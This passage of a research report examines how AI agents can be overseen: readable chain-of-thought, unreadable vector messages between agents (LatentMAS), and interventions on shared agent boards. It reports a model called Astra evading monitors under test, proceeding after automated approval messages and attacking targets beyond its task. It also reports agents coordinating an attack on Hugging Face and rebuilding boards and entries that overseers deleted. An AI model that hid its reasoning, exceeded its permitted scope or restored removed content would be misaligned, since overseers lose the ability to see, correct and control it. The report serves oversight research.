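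The argument from necessity still has some support. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and asked it to solve them secretly while doing other work. A monitor with full access always detected this. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, so the argument now covers fewer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

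OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the findings come largely from tests in which the company pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That limits how much we can infer about ordinary use from the evasion results. But the lower scores also appeared when nobody pushed Astra to hide anything. OpenAI does not yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so well, though it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training.

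OpenAI is also confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the change in control. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can run the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. If the 60 layers in the earlier example ran four times in one pass, the model could complete all 200 steps without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

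### Agents that exchange vectors

Some researchers have removed the text between agents as well. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, present LatentMAS, in which agents reason and communicate with vectors and only the last agent writes words. In one version, copies of the same model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and calculates its final vector, h. A language model would normally use h to choose a token, but LatentMAS converts it directly into the next input, e.
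2. The planner repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting vectors latent thoughts.
3. The program copies the planner's KV cache, which holds the keys and values that its attention heads have calculated at every layer. It puts this cache in front of the critic's own, so the critic can draw on the planner's work as if it were earlier text.
4. The critic and refiner do the same, and the solver writes the answer.

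The conversion in step 1 is:

e = h W_a, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in turns tokens into input vectors, W_out turns final vectors into token scores, and the sign ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. Together they turn a final vector into one that resembles a normal input. LatentMAS needs no training, but its agents must have layers of the same shape.

Other systems train a connection between agents. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes an agent's final hidden states through a small adapter. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) transfers caches between models from different families, and reports that caches sent from a Mistral model to a Qwen model worked better than text on three sets of tasks.

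### How much the vectors help

LatentMAS shows a much clearer gain in speed than in accuracy. Zou and colleagues report that it was about four times as fast as teams that used text and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens. They also report average accuracy gains over those teams of 2.8% for agents in sequence and 4.6% for specialists who report to a summariser. Their individual scores for Qwen models suggest smaller average gains of 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, and the text teams did better in eight of the 48 comparisons.

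In a further experiment, vector messages alone did not help. The table compares its results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the all-text team's scores from the main experiment.

| Reasoning | Messages | School mathematics | Programming | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Text | Vectors | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Vectors | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
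| Vectors | Vectors | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

When the agents reasoned in text, replacing their messages with vectors lowered all three scores. The short limit on text messages also put the third version at a disadvantage. On these figures, a designer who wants to keep readable reasoning has no reason to give up readable messages.

Other results are also mixed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which vectors matched text but never beat it, and an audit by Zhang and Emu which found that agents can appear to communicate while little information passes between them. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a test for this, in which the receiving agent is given a cache from a different question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy is 60% with no cache, 68% with a mismatched cache and 70% with the right one. Eight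 of the ten points would then come from having any cache, and only two from what the sender had worked out about the question.

### What the overseer loses

A person cannot read a KV cache, so Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context. Only the cache goes to the next agent. The researchers checked the text in 100 cases. They found it correct in 77 of the 80 where the agents' final answer was right, and found errors in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong.

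Zou and colleagues conclude that the debug text is a reliable probe of the latent thoughts. It may well help a developer guess where a run went wrong. But the same model is likely to succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones whether it works in text or vectors, so the text and the vectors could lead to the same answer through different reasoning. An overseer who corrected a mistake in the debug text would also change nothing that the next agent receives.

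LatentMAS also exposes a gap in Drexler's argument. The critic can use the planner's output, as he says a downstream system must, but people cannot read it. Separate roles keep plans readable only if designers require the agents to exchange text or another notation people understand.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that message vectors may contain sensitive information even when people cannot read them. An overseer may then be unable to find a leak that the receiving agent can easily use.

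### How well the four interventions work

Changing the rule that chooses the next action has clear effects. Hearsay-II made fewer errors with its opportunistic scheduler than without one, and ARIADNE solved more problems with its full search than with its greedy version. But these experiments compared automatic rules and did not test whether a person could prevent harm by holding an action back. BB1's queue would have made it easy to hold actions back, and OPUS operators could halt whole processes. Among the recent systems, OpenAI's reviewer for risky actions comes closest, but the company had tried it only on runs it already knew were harmful.

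Holding an action back works only if the system waits for an answer. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes simulated cybersecurity tests run by the AI Security Institute. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, it had recognised in its chain of thought that the messages were automated. The program that runs an agent's tools therefore has to enforce the delay, as BB1's scheduler could.

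Restrictions on writing have good experimental support in one case, MAPLE-Guard, whose checks on what agents could store and share sharply reduced the damage from poisoned entries. ARIADNE's rule that agents cannot change the problem model is sensible, but its designers did not test the system without it. Such rules also cover only the stores that designers know about. OpenAI could have restricted an official message board and still missed the directory names in its package store.

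Editing an entry works best when researchers know which part of the system uses it. Swapping two concepts in Claude's J-space usually changed the answer as expected on one set of questions, but did so less reliably on a broader set. In Terrarium, false messages had no clear effect on the agents' joint score. In the final version of Hearsay-II, correcting a rating would not have updated phrases already built on it. For LbMAS and most other language-model boards, the benefit of correcting a message is still an assumption.

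Adding a clear instruction can be more effective than correcting what agents have written. In the Institute's simulated tests, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Agents may give more weight to an instruction from the person who sets the task than to a message from another agent, so this result does not show that a correction on a shared board would work as well.

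Removing a module is safest where other modules can do the same work, but those modules may then continue the behaviour that the overseer wanted to stop. On the Artifactory board, other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face without the main organiser. Switching off a few attention heads in Claude, by contrast, greatly reduced its ability to report a planted concept, because other heads did not take over their work.

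### When a deleted entry comes back

A module with private state may restore an entry after an overseer deletes it. Suppose an agent reads a document, concludes that a server is unsafe, posts a warning on the board and keeps notes in its own memory. An overseer finds that the conclusion is wrong and deletes the warning. On its next turn, the agent finds the warning missing and posts it again from its notes, which the deletion did not change.

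Classical blackboard systems could also restore deleted entries. BB1 could have reposted a deleted focus, and Hearsay-II's word verifier could have recovered a deleted word from another module's private store. Neither team reports trying such a deletion.

The experiments on Claude give more direct evidence of rebuilding, although the researchers swapped concepts rather than deleting them. When they changed a concept only outside the J-space, later layers apparently wrote the new concept into the J-space. An overseer who edits one layer may therefore find that the old concept has returned a few layers later.

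Agents have also used backups to keep real boards going on Artifactory and the German wiki, and they started a new board after OpenAI replaced the whole Artifactory store. These incidents show that deletion can fail, but not how often agents rebuild entries or whether they do so from private notes, surviving copies or fresh reasoning.

An overseer could find out why a deleted entry returns by deleting it in many repeated runs, leaving the agent's private memory intact in half of them and clearing it in the other half. If the entry returned in 18 of 20 runs with the memory and 3 of 20 without it, the memory would be the main source, and clearing it would usually be enough to keep the entry from returning. If the entry returned about equally often in both, the agent would probably be working it out again from the task or the other messages.

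In that second case, the overseer would have to correct the information that leads to the entry or block the entry each time an agent tries to write it. Blocking is difficult on a board that holds free text, because a language model can reword the conclusion and a filter that recognises only the deleted message would let the new version through.
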